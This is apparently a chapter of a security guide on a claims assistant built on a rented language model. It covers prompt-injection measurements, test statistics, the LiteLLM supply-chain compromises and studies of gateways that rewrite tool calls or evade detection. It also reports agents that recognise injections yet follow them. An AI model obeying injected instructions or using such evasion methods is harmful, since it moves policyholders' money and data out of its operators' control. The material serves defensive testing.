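The insurer can report a weakness in the model and then wait. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme for safety and abuse problems, including some that do not qualify as conventional security vulnerabilities. Meanwhile, the insurer might add a filter that scans incoming documents, but filters also block harmless ones. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to detect injections in web pages. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean pages, while a small detector they trained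 for the task flagged between 1% and 7%. They also found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while doing a task. Restricting the tools available to the model is more reliable because it works even when the model follows an injection.

### What the testing frameworks add

Testers usually base such a list on an existing one, such as the ranking of risks for applications built on language models published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. For the August 2026 edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared experts' judgement with thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the risks in order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (more power than the task requires), supply chain risks, data and model poisoning,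 unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the search index, and improper output handling. The insurer's testers can test for most of these directly. For poisoning and the supply chain, they can examine the insurer's own documents and libraries, but not the model's training data or components.

The ranking helps a team decide what to test first. For the testing itself, OWASP has a separate AI Testing Guide, first released in November 2025 (Srivastava, *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*). The guide begins with threat modelling and then covers the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. The insurer can carry out the application tests in full. For infrastructure and data, it can test only its own servers and documents, and it can test the model only by sending it prompts. A plan that marks all four areas as tested without recording these limits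 would overstate its coverage.

NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. For a rented model, it is mainly useful for describing a test precisely. Testers can state that they had only query access and therefore could not look for poisoned training data. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques, with case studies, and is modelled on the ATT&CK catalogue that many security teams already use. It helps testers plan a whole campaign, from finding out which model the assistant uses to obtaining the money. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) maps its risks to both NIST and ATLAS, so a team can start with the ranking and look up the related entries as needed.

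Testing only single questions and answers will miss attacks that develop over several interactions. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists several threats that appear once a system takes many steps and keeps a memory, including unauthorised tool use and poisoned memories. The claims assistant keeps case notes, so its testers should also file one claim, wait for the assistant to save its note, and then file another.

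### How often injection works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest public measurements, run with staff from several AI companies and two government institutes. Over about three weeks, 464 contestants made roughly 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking a mailbox, and let the contestant write part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. An attack generally counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid this in its final answer.

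Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the customer's choice of model makes a large difference. These figures are too low for the claims assistant because they count only attacks in which the model also concealed the harmful action. The insurer loses its money whether or not the assistant conceals the payment, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts.

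An average over many scenarios is also a poor guide to any one of them. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. An insurer whose assistant resembles one of those 13 faces a higher rate of successful attacks than the 0.5% average, and it can't tell whether its assistant resembles one without testing its own service.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. A real claimant would usually know less. But the bound holds only for attackers as skilled and persistent as the contestants, and attackers have since improved. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks from this contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then had a swarm of AI agents develop new attacks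 and share notes, and found that even models with good scores on public tests followed injected instructions. Resistance fell as the attacking model became more capable. The researchers had switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, so a live service may do better. Still, a clean test result can lose value as attackers' tools improve, even if the service has not changed.

### What fifty failures prove

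Suppose the testers upload hostile invoices 50 times and the assistant never makes an improper payment. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which 50 failures would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The test therefore cannot rule out an attack that works 5.8% of the time. At that rate, a fraudster who filed 12 claims would have about an even chance of at least one payment. When every attempt fails, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so it takes about 300 failures to bring the bound down to 1% and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%. If one of the 50 attempts succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 9%.

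Low success rates matter because attackers can keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Testers who try it 50 times have about a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed.

The bound depends on what the testers count as an attempt. If they write 30 hostile invoices and upload each one ten times, the 300 results may not be independent. If success depends almost entirely on the wording, the repeats add little, and the bound is closer to the 9.5% that 30 attempts would give than to the 1% for 300 independent attempts. The testers also need to restore the case notes after each attempt, or attempt 12 may succeed because of something attempt 11 left behind.

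The insurer also shouldn't add 50 failures in March to 50 in April and report 100. The sum is valid only if the same configuration was tested in both months, and the insurer can't confirm that.

Testers need to repeat successful attacks too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. A tester who sees one improper payment has found a real weakness, even if the insurer's engineers try the same attack once and it fails.

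### Attackers who learn from failure

The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier failures, but a fraudster can read the assistant's refusal and rewrite the invoice. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure teaches the attacker enough to raise the next attempt's chance by one percentage point. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 90%, compared with 18% if the attacker learned nothing. The testers' upper bound applies only to texts like the ones they tried, and an attacker may use different ones.

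Chen and colleagues took prompt injections from real websites and tried them unchanged on several browser agents, where they succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. When they allowed up to 64 attempts per task and had a model rewrite the injection after each failure, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%, depending on the agent. Some of that rise may come from repeated attempts alone. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 64 would succeed in 93% of cases. The experiment shows what a determined attacker can achieve, but these totals don't show how much of the rise came from rewriting the injections.

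Defences that look perfect against fixed attacks can also fail badly against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers, and Kurakin and colleagues summarise the result as a rise in attack success from nearly zero to more than 90%.

The insurer should therefore pay for two kinds of testing. A fixed set of attacks, repeated many times, gives a success rate that the insurer can compare from month to month. Skilled testers who can adapt their attacks within a stated budget of hours and attempts give a better idea of what a fraudster could do. Their result is hard to express as a probability, so "nobody obtained a payment in 40 hours" is a less misleading summary than a percentage.

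### What the report should record

The test report should give enough detail for a reader to judge whether its results still apply. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the model name, date, settings and route. The report should include these and the region, the type of account, and hashes of the insurer's code, system prompt and tool descriptions. For each kind of attack, it should state how many texts the testers used, how many times they tried each, how many attempts succeeded, and whether the testers could adapt their attacks. It also has to define success. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attack in the human contest succeeded only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. The automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

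Gaps need recording as carefully as findings. Google's *Penetration Testing Guidelines* require reports to mention areas that the testers could not assess, and ask for a configuration review where a third party's service is off limits. The insurer's report might say:

Between 2 and 6 March, testers uploaded 300 different hostile invoices, once each, and obtained no improper payment. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate for invoices of this kind is 1%. Two testers then spent 40 hours adapting their attacks, without success. The provider did not permit tests of its misuse filters. The results describe the configuration in use on those dates.

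The last sentence keeps the claim from becoming an unbound one, and the report can then list the events that end its validity.

| Event | Results that no longer apply |
|---|---|
| The insurer changes its access checks or refund code | Findings about the code it changed |
| The insurer changes the system prompt, a tool description or the document search | Success rates for injection and data leakage |
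| The insurer gives the assistant a new tool or a higher payment limit | The estimate of the worst possible loss, and any injection result that did not include the new power |
| The model name changes, or the provider announces an update behind it | Every result that depends on the model's behaviour |
| Requests start going through another gateway, host, region or type of account | Every result that depends on the model's behaviour, and any finding about the old route |
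| Researchers publish a stronger method of attack | Conclusions drawn from failed attacks |

Results about the refund code can last for years if the code stays the same. Results about the model should expire on a set date as well as after listed events, because the insurer will not hear about every change. The date should depend mainly on how much money the assistant could lose before the next test. The insurer might accept a three-month-old result if there is a firm daily limit on total refunds, even though the model may have changed the day after the test.

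## What do bills of materials, signatures and version pins cover?

The test report includes hashes of the insurer's own code, but that code depends on outside packages, some of which bring in further packages that nobody at the insurer chose. Software teams control such packages with lockfiles, bills of materials and signatures. All three work on files, so they can cover the orchestration library but not the model behind the provider's endpoint. These controls have limits even for files. Attackers planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM twice in 2026, and the second malicious release carried a genuine signature.

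### How each control works

Python developers usually install packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. If they don't pin a version, they get the newest one, so two machines set up on different days may run different code. A lockfile pins every package, including indirect dependencies, and records each one's hash. The installer then rejects any file whose hash differs. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the output of `pip freeze` is not a lockfile, because it lists versions without hashes.

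A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the insurer locked it, but the file may have been malicious from the start. If a developer refreshes the lockfile while the newest release is malicious, every machine that uses the lockfile will install the malware.

A software bill of materials is most useful after an attack, when a maintainer announces that a version is malicious and the insurer needs to know whether it has that version anywhere. The list doesn't block anything, and it records a malicious release the same way as a clean one.

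A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key signed this exact file. Build provenance adds a record of how the file was built, including the source repository and the build service. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades how hard that record is to forge. At build level 1, the record exists but may be unsigned. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it, and level 3 requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. These levels don't measure whether the source code is safe. The customer also has to compare the record with what it expected, or a wrong repository name could go unnoticed.

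Model signing does the same for weights. The publisher hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, and anyone who downloads the model can check their copy against it. If the insurer downloads a small open-weight model to scan invoices for injected instructions, it can detect a swapped file this way. It can't do this for the model that decides claims, because it has no files to check. A valid signature also doesn't rule out poisoned training data, since the publisher may have signed the model without knowing.

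### March: a release that bypassed the pipeline

LiteLLM is an attractive target because gateway libraries hold the keys for all the providers a company uses (*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*). On 24 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers appear to have bypassed the official build pipeline and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

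The malware in litellm 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the part of the package that contained it. Version 1.82.8 was worse because installing it was enough to trigger the malware (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). *Three's a Crowd*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, abused a type of file that Python processes every time it starts.

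It is still unclear how the attackers got the publishing credential. LiteLLM believes it leaked through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that ran in its build pipeline and that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* list the shared build environment as a contributing factor. But BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined a sample of build logs from 19 to 24 March and found the clean version of Trivy in every run sampled. Other runs may have used the compromised version, or the credential may have leaked another way.

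The accounts also differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's timeline gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI controls the registry, so its figure is probably more reliable, and a customer checking its own logs should use the longer period anyway.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, or roughly 780 a minute. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations had no version pin. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

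LiteLLM then tightened its release process. It moved releases to a separate repository, began signing its Docker images (software packaged with everything it needs to run), and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived upload tokens with short-lived ones. These defences were in place when the next attack came, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

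### October: a malicious release with a genuine signature

The second attack began in May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of an experimental tool for running coding agents. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), staff quickly noticed the error, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

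On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the tool and take the access token that let the agents submit code to GitHub. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because GitHub treats such a token as having already passed it. The attacker then ran build jobs that leaked more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.

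On 21 October the attacker tried to change where the release repository fetched its source code from. The repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. The pipeline then built from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real "BerriAI/litellm", as The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports.

Normally one engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and an account locked to a physical device in the company's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the device requirement anyway, though with more risk of being noticed.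 LiteLLM says its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0.

The package reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The Docker images appeared at 11:46, and LiteLLM did not finish removing them until 14:20, partly because it had to wake the people with access to the registry. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. The malware took the provider keys stored in a LiteLLM gateway's database, and every hour it fetched and ran more code from the attacker.

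Wiz estimated that there were about 49,000 downloads, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Park cautions that this figure includes copies made by mirrors and build caches, so it isn't a count of infected machines. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials. Wiz said this fitted a known fraud in which criminals run AI services on stolen accounts and leave the victims with the bill. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

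### Which controls would have helped

| Customer's control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes, made before the attack | Keeps the malware out | Keeps the malware out |
| Three-day wait before installing new releases | Keeps the malware out | Keeps the malware out |
| Docker tag such as "latest" or "main-stable" | Gets a clean image | Gets the malware |
| Signature check | No signature from the official pipeline to check | Passes the malware |
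| Comparison of the package with its public source | Exposes the change | Exposes the change |
| Bill of materials | Helps find affected machines afterwards | Helps find affected machines afterwards |

The simplest controls, version and hash pins, would have worked best. LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the March attack because its build pinned its dependencies. A version pin without a hash would also have blocked both attacks on PyPI, because the attackers added new versions and did not change existing ones. Docker tags are less safe because a publisher can point them at a different image. In October the pipeline moved "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" to the malicious image, so a customer who assumed "main-stable" was a fixed version got the malware. Pinning the image's hash would have prevented this.

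A waiting period works because other people usually find the malware first. Both malicious releases were gone from PyPI within three hours, so a three-day delay would have been more than enough. But if every customer waited, fewer people would come across the malware early, and detection would depend mainly on researchers who scan new packages.

The signature check missed the October attack because the real pipeline had built and signed the files, so the signature was valid. Provenance might have done better if it had recorded where the source code came from and the customer had required the exact name "BerriAI/litellm". But provenance often names only the repository in which the build ran, and here that was the real one. In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the build process instead of a key that someone could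 steal. That is an improvement, but the October attacker didn't need to steal the key, and an attacker who took over the pipeline again could still get valid signatures from it.

Comparing the package with the public source would have exposed both attacks. LiteLLM used this method after March to check its older releases. Singh compared the October package with the project's history file by file and found five edited files. Four edits were harmless lines that also appear in clean releases, and the fifth was the single line that loaded the malware. A check that required an exact match would therefore also have flagged clean releases, and developers tend to ignore false alarms after a while.

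Pinning also preserves an old version's flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM told customers to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it announced a verified release. It later disclosed a flaw in how the gateway checked API keys, which let attackers insert commands into its database queries. That flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so customers who stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the malware but were still exposed to the flaw. A similar conflict arose in October. According to Park, LiteLLM advised customers to stay on 1.106.2 or earlier while it prepared to disclose other vulnerabilities on 27 October, and at that point only customers of its private registry had the fix. PyPI therefore recommends combining a waiting period with vulnerability scanning, so that users can install urgent fixes without waiting.

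The insurer can apply these controls to LiteLLM only if its own software includes LiteLLM, perhaps as an indirect dependency of the orchestration library. If the gateway's operator runs LiteLLM, the operator's version pins determine whether malware reaches the machine that processes policyholders' messages. The insurer can ask for the operator's bill of materials and update policy, but a dishonest operator could supply false ones.

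### A bill of materials entry for a rented model

The two main formats for bills of materials now have fields for AI. CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains, can list a machine-learning model as a component and attach a model card covering its task, architecture, training data, measured performance and limitations. Such a document is called an ML-BOM. SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard, has an AI profile with similar fields, plus links from a model to the datasets used to train and test it. The profile also includes a field for a download location, which makes sense for open weights but not for a model that the insurer can only query.

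CycloneDX can list a rented model as a remote service, which describes it better than a component entry does. The service entry can include the provider, the endpoints, and the data that crosses into someone else's control. It has no field for a hash, which is appropriate because the insurer has no copy of the model to hash. If the insurer lists the model as a component, a reader may assume that the insurer has a copy.

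An entry for the claims assistant, with invented names for the provider and gateway, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Remote service | Insurer's code |
| Provider | Example AI, through Example Gateway | Contracts; gateway operator's word that requests reach Example AI |
| Model name requested | example-large-2026-01-15 | Insurer's logs |
| What the name fixes | Weights only; filters and software may change | Provider's word |
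| Data sent | Claimants' messages, policy extracts, case notes | Insurer's code and logs |
| Place of processing | European Union | Provider's word |
| Hash of the weights | Not available | None |
| Architecture and size | Not disclosed | None |
| Training data | Public and licensed text up to June 2025 | Provider's word |
| Safety evaluation | Provider's report of 15 January 2026 | Provider's word |
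| Tests of this service | Penetration test, 2–6 March 2026 | Insurer's testers, for those dates |

The insurer can establish what it asked for and what it sent. For almost everything about the model, it has to rely on what the provider says and, in this example, on what the gateway operator says too. The insurer should date each of the provider's statements, because the provider can revise its documentation. It should also record anything it doesn't know as unknown, instead of copying a likely value from the provider's marketing.

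Software that validates these files won't reveal the gaps, because it checks that required fields are present and correctly formatted, and the formats require very little about a model. A bill can pass validation with a hash for each of 300 packages and only a name for the model used to decide whether to pay. The name is still useful if the provider announces a fault in that model, because the insurer can look up which of its services use it.

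CoSAI tells customers to ask the provider for a bill of materials. The bill might list a dataset or serving package with a known problem, which the insurer could then ask about. But the insurer couldn't compare the bill with the system that answers its requests. Hardware attestation might eventually allow part of that comparison.

### NIST's secure development profile

NIST SP 800-218A (2024) adds recommendations on building and protecting AI models to NIST's general framework for secure software development. It is written for companies that produce models, companies that build systems on them, and organisations that buy those systems. The insurer belongs to the second group, so some recommendations apply to its own prompts, code and tests.

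Only the provider can follow the profile's recommendations on training, such as protecting weights against unauthorised changes and analysing training data for signs of poisoning before use. The insurer can ask who is able to change the weights after the final safety evaluation, and whether the provider checks the weights' hash each time it loads them onto a server. A provider could easily answer the second question, and a yes would cover a check that the insurer can't make itself. But NIST doesn't certify companies against the profile, so a provider that says it follows SP 800-218A is reporting its own assessment.

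### Audit reports, certificates and questionnaires

Customers that can't inspect a supplier often ask for a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant's opinion on the supplier's controls. The supplier describes its system, and the auditor tests the controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

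The auditor generally works from samples. To test how the company controls changes, the auditor might pick 25 software changes from the period and check whether each was approved. This helps show whether staff can alter production systems on their own or read customers' prompts without a reason. But the auditor doesn't upload hostile invoices to see what the model does. OpenAI released the overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025 deliberately, so an auditor looking for an approval would probably have found one. Processing integrity comes closest to the insurer's concern, but the auditor tests it against the supplier's own specification, which leaves out most of the model behaviour the insurer relies on.

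The October attack on LiteLLM would also have been hard to catch with sampling. The release record would have listed one engineer who started the release and another who approved it, as the relaxed rule required. An auditor might have found the unrevoked key, but only by choosing that incident for the sample and testing whether the key still worked.

The insurer should also read a report's scope. A supplier can exclude its own suppliers from the examination, so a gateway operator's clean report may not cover the model provider. The report also usually lists controls that the auditor assumed customers would run, and the insurer needs to check that it runs them.

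ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and monitoring. An outside certification body reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. It is reasonable evidence that the company has a process for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but not that its decisions are sound. Models differed widely in the injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, yet their providers could hold the same certificate.

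A questionnaire lets the insurer ask about its own concerns, but the supplier writes the answers and nobody else has to check them. General questions also get general answers. In September 2026, LiteLLM could have honestly said that it had a process for revoking exposed keys, because staff had identified the leaked keys in May as needing revocation. Asking when the company last exposed a credential and how it confirmed that the credential had stopped working would have revealed more. The insurer could ask the model provider which parts of the serving configuration changed under its model name in the past six months and how many of those changes it announced. If the provider refuses to disclose more than the law requires, the insurer should record the refusal in the model's entry and test more often.

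## What can go wrong at a gateway between the service and the model?

A gateway's operator can read and alter everything that passes between the insurer and the model. In tests published in 2026, researchers caught a small share of gateways, nearly all of them free, rewriting tool calls or using credentials that had passed through them. Some paid gateways' answers or token charges differed from the official API's without explanation. The insurer can't check whether a response is the one the model produced, but its own code can limit what an altered response does.

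### Why encryption does not protect the request

The insurer's connection to the gateway uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic. TLS stops outsiders from reading or changing data on its way between two computers, and a certificate shows the insurer's software that it has reached the right one. Here that computer is the gateway, where the first encrypted connection ends and a second one begins. Someone who controls the gateway can therefore read or change the data there without breaking the encryption or forging a certificate. Stricter certificate checks wouldn't prevent this, because they would only confirm that the insurer had reached its own gateway.

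Xie and colleagues explain that the plain text inside the gateway includes messages, documents, tool descriptions, tool results and any credentials in the traffic. For the claims assistant, it also includes policyholders' medical details and the insurer's rules on what to pay. An operator could copy all of it without changing any answers, so testing the answers would not reveal the copying.

A gateway can rewrite the model's responses even when the customer has its own account with the provider. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) estimates that about 88% of mainstream agents (programs in which a model acts through tools) use a bring-your-own-key arrangement, in which the customer supplies its own provider key but routes the traffic through a gateway.

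There may also be more than one gateway. A reseller may buy access from a larger reseller, which may use another service to reach the provider. The customer configures only the first gateway. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one compromised gateway can change a tool call without the others detecting it.

### One altered tool call

In the suitcase claim, a gateway could replace the bank account number and leave the €140 unchanged, so that the insurer's code pays a stranger. The code then reports the payment to the model, but this message also goes through the gateway, which can restore the original account number. The report then matches the model's original output, so the model writes a confirmation.

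A week later the policyholder complains. The insurer's log contains the altered tool call, so it looks as if the model chose the wrong account. When engineers replay the claim, the model chooses the right account, so they may attribute the error to random variation. A better system prompt would not have prevented the error, because the tool call was altered after the model produced it.

The harm depends on what the tools can access. Xie and colleagues consider coding agents the most serious case, because an altered command runs on a developer's machine with the developer's permissions. The claims assistant can do less, but without a cap on the number of refunds, the gateway could repeat the theft many times.

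### Faults without an attacker

Well-meaning operators can also introduce faults. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) examined software that translates and forwards requests between providers. One proxy switched off the safety filters on Google's Gemini models and did not log the change. When one provider returned errors, a gateway sent the request to another and reported success. In the tests, authentication headers also went to the second provider during such a switch, and the gateway billed interrupted answers as complete. The researchers reported 26 public issues, of which maintainers had fixed seven by 15 October 2026.

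The hidden switch of provider is probably the most serious of these problems for the insurer. Its penetration test covered one model, but the gateway may send a policyholder's claim to another whenever the usual provider is busy. If the gateway lets customers turn this fallback off, the insurer should do so for refund decisions and accept an occasional error message.

Intruders can also take over an honest operator's gateway, as happened in the LiteLLM compromises. An insurer that runs its own gateway no longer has to trust an outside operator, but it has to keep the software patched. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes a LiteLLM flaw, published in August, that let anyone with a gateway key make the gateway send its provider credentials to an address they chose.

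### Gateways from open marketplaces

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid gateways and 400 free ones for deliberate abuse. They bought the paid services on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected the free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a summary of the paper, the researchers ran a coding agent through each gateway in an isolated environment, executed every tool call returned, and monitored files, processes and network connections. They counted a gateway as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call so that the agent would run a command or install a package under an attacker's control.

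Nine gateways did this, one paid and eight free. Two of the free ones hid it. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other acted only when the agent was working on certain kinds of programming project and running commands without a person's approval. A short trial before signing up would probably have found nothing wrong with either.

The researchers also planted credentials for Amazon's cloud and watched for anyone using them. This happened with seventeen free gateways, and one gateway emptied a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50 after the wallet's key passed through it. They saw no such abuse among the paid gateways, but they would not have detected an operator that stole a credential and kept it for later.

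These rates don't describe established gateways. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free services. The study excluded enterprise and invitation-only gateways, and it did not test LiteLLM or the large commercial gateway OpenRouter. The rate for paid services is also very uncertain. Even if the 28 paid services had been a random sample, finding one bad gateway among them would be consistent with a true share from about 0.1% to 18%.

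Liu and colleagues also investigated how other people's traffic can reach strangers. They leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in groups that gateway operators use, and other people ran 100 million tokens through it. They also set up poorly protected gateways as decoys, which outsiders built into their own routes. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking anyone. The users had configured only the first gateway in the chain and could not see that their work passed through a stranger's server. The insurer's contract should therefore require the operator to name every company between itself and the provider.

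### Twenty gateways that take credit cards

Wu and colleagues studied services that a small company might choose. They found candidates by asking chatbots, reading community lists and searching the web in English. Their main selection rules required public prices, an English interface, and payment by credit card or PayPal with a deposit of at most $15. The sample wasn't random, and it left out services that only take cryptocurrency.

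For each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official model usually got right and cheaper models often missed, and asked each question five times. Claude Opus 5 scored 41% at the worst gateway, compared with 100% through the official API. Seven of the ten low-price gateways were flagged for different answers, against two of the ten others. This is limited evidence for avoiding low-price gateways, because if price made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still arise about 7% of the time. The researchers had also enlarged the sample after a pilot with low-price services. Two gateways at the official price were flagged, so paying full price isn't much of a safeguard.

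A flag doesn't identify the cause. One flagged gateway appeared to wrap requests in instructions meant for a coding tool, which could lower the scores even if the model hadn't changed. Another was flagged in the second round only because it refused 29 of 135 harmless requests. A clean result doesn't rule out substitution either. When the researchers simulated a gateway that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, their test detected it 4% of the time.

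On retesting, nine of the 35 gateway-model pairs were flagged again, 19 stayed clear, and seven changed. In one of those seven, a gateway that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round but scored 25 percentage points below the official API in the second. Asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes replied that the prize had not yet been awarded. This is consistent with the gateway sending part of its traffic to an older model, though the test cannot confirm it.

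In the first round, four gateways returned a total of 30 forbidden tool calls, 24 of them from a single gateway. All 30 named a dummy tool that the researchers had declared but never used, so the calls don't look like an attack. But the official APIs returned none, so the insurer cannot assume that a setting that forbids tools will still work when requests pass through a gateway.

Five gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For one question, the official API counted 36 tokens, while three gateways reported about 4,400. They may have added a long system prompt or counted differently. Account balances showed that one of the five charged for the extra tokens. Those tokens cost less than a tenth of a cent on that question at the gateway's discounted rate for repeated text. A hidden system prompt would worry the insurer more than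 the bill, because it could change how the assistant treats a claim and nobody at the insurer would have read it.

### Nine injecting gateways in one study and none in the other

Wu and colleagues confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that 2.1% of the gateways in their sample injected code. Wu and colleagues' responses came from about 20 gateways, each of which answered many similar requests, so the number of gateways is a better sample size to use than the number of responses. If 2.1% of all gateways injected code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. Even if the 20 gateways were a random sample, finding no injection would leave a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the share of gateways that inject.

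The two studies also gave dishonest operators different opportunities. Liu and colleagues ran an agent that executed commands and handled credentials. Wu and colleagues sent coding and setup requests with no secrets or planted credentials, so their study gives no evidence about credential theft. They also didn't execute anything the gateways returned. They sent most gateways far more than 50 requests, so simply delaying an attack might not have hidden it from them. But a gateway that attacks only unsupervised coding sessions would have had no reason to act.

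Neither study gives the insurer a rate it can use. Its gateway is probably more like those that Wu and colleagues tested, but an attacker has more to gain from the claims assistant, which uses tools and moves money, than from the requests in their tests.

### Identity, memory and bills

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways with a set of checks they named GateScope. They trained classifiers to recognise 24 models from features such as answer correctness, number of reasoning steps and formatting. The GPT-5 classifier recognised 97% of responses from the official API and between 13% and 97% at the nine gateways that offered GPT-5. The low figures suggest that some gateways substituted another model, but instructions that change how a model writes could also cause such a classifier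 to misidentify its responses.

They also tested memory with a 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference, changes it and later asks the model to recall it. Through OpenAI's own API, GPT-4o passed every check in all five runs. Through one gateway, it passed the second-to-last check in only one run and the last check in only two. The gateway may have used a weaker model or dropped earlier messages to save tokens. In a long claim, dropped messages could include the policyholder's statement that the airline had already paid her. The comparison with OpenAI's own API is essential because the smaller GPT-4o mini failed most of the late checks even there.

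For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged exactly their published price multiplied by the token count they reported. The other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more. An insurer can easily repeat this check, but it only tests the multiplication. Wu and colleagues' results show that a gateway can apply the right price to a token count that nobody can explain.

### How well defences on the customer's side worked

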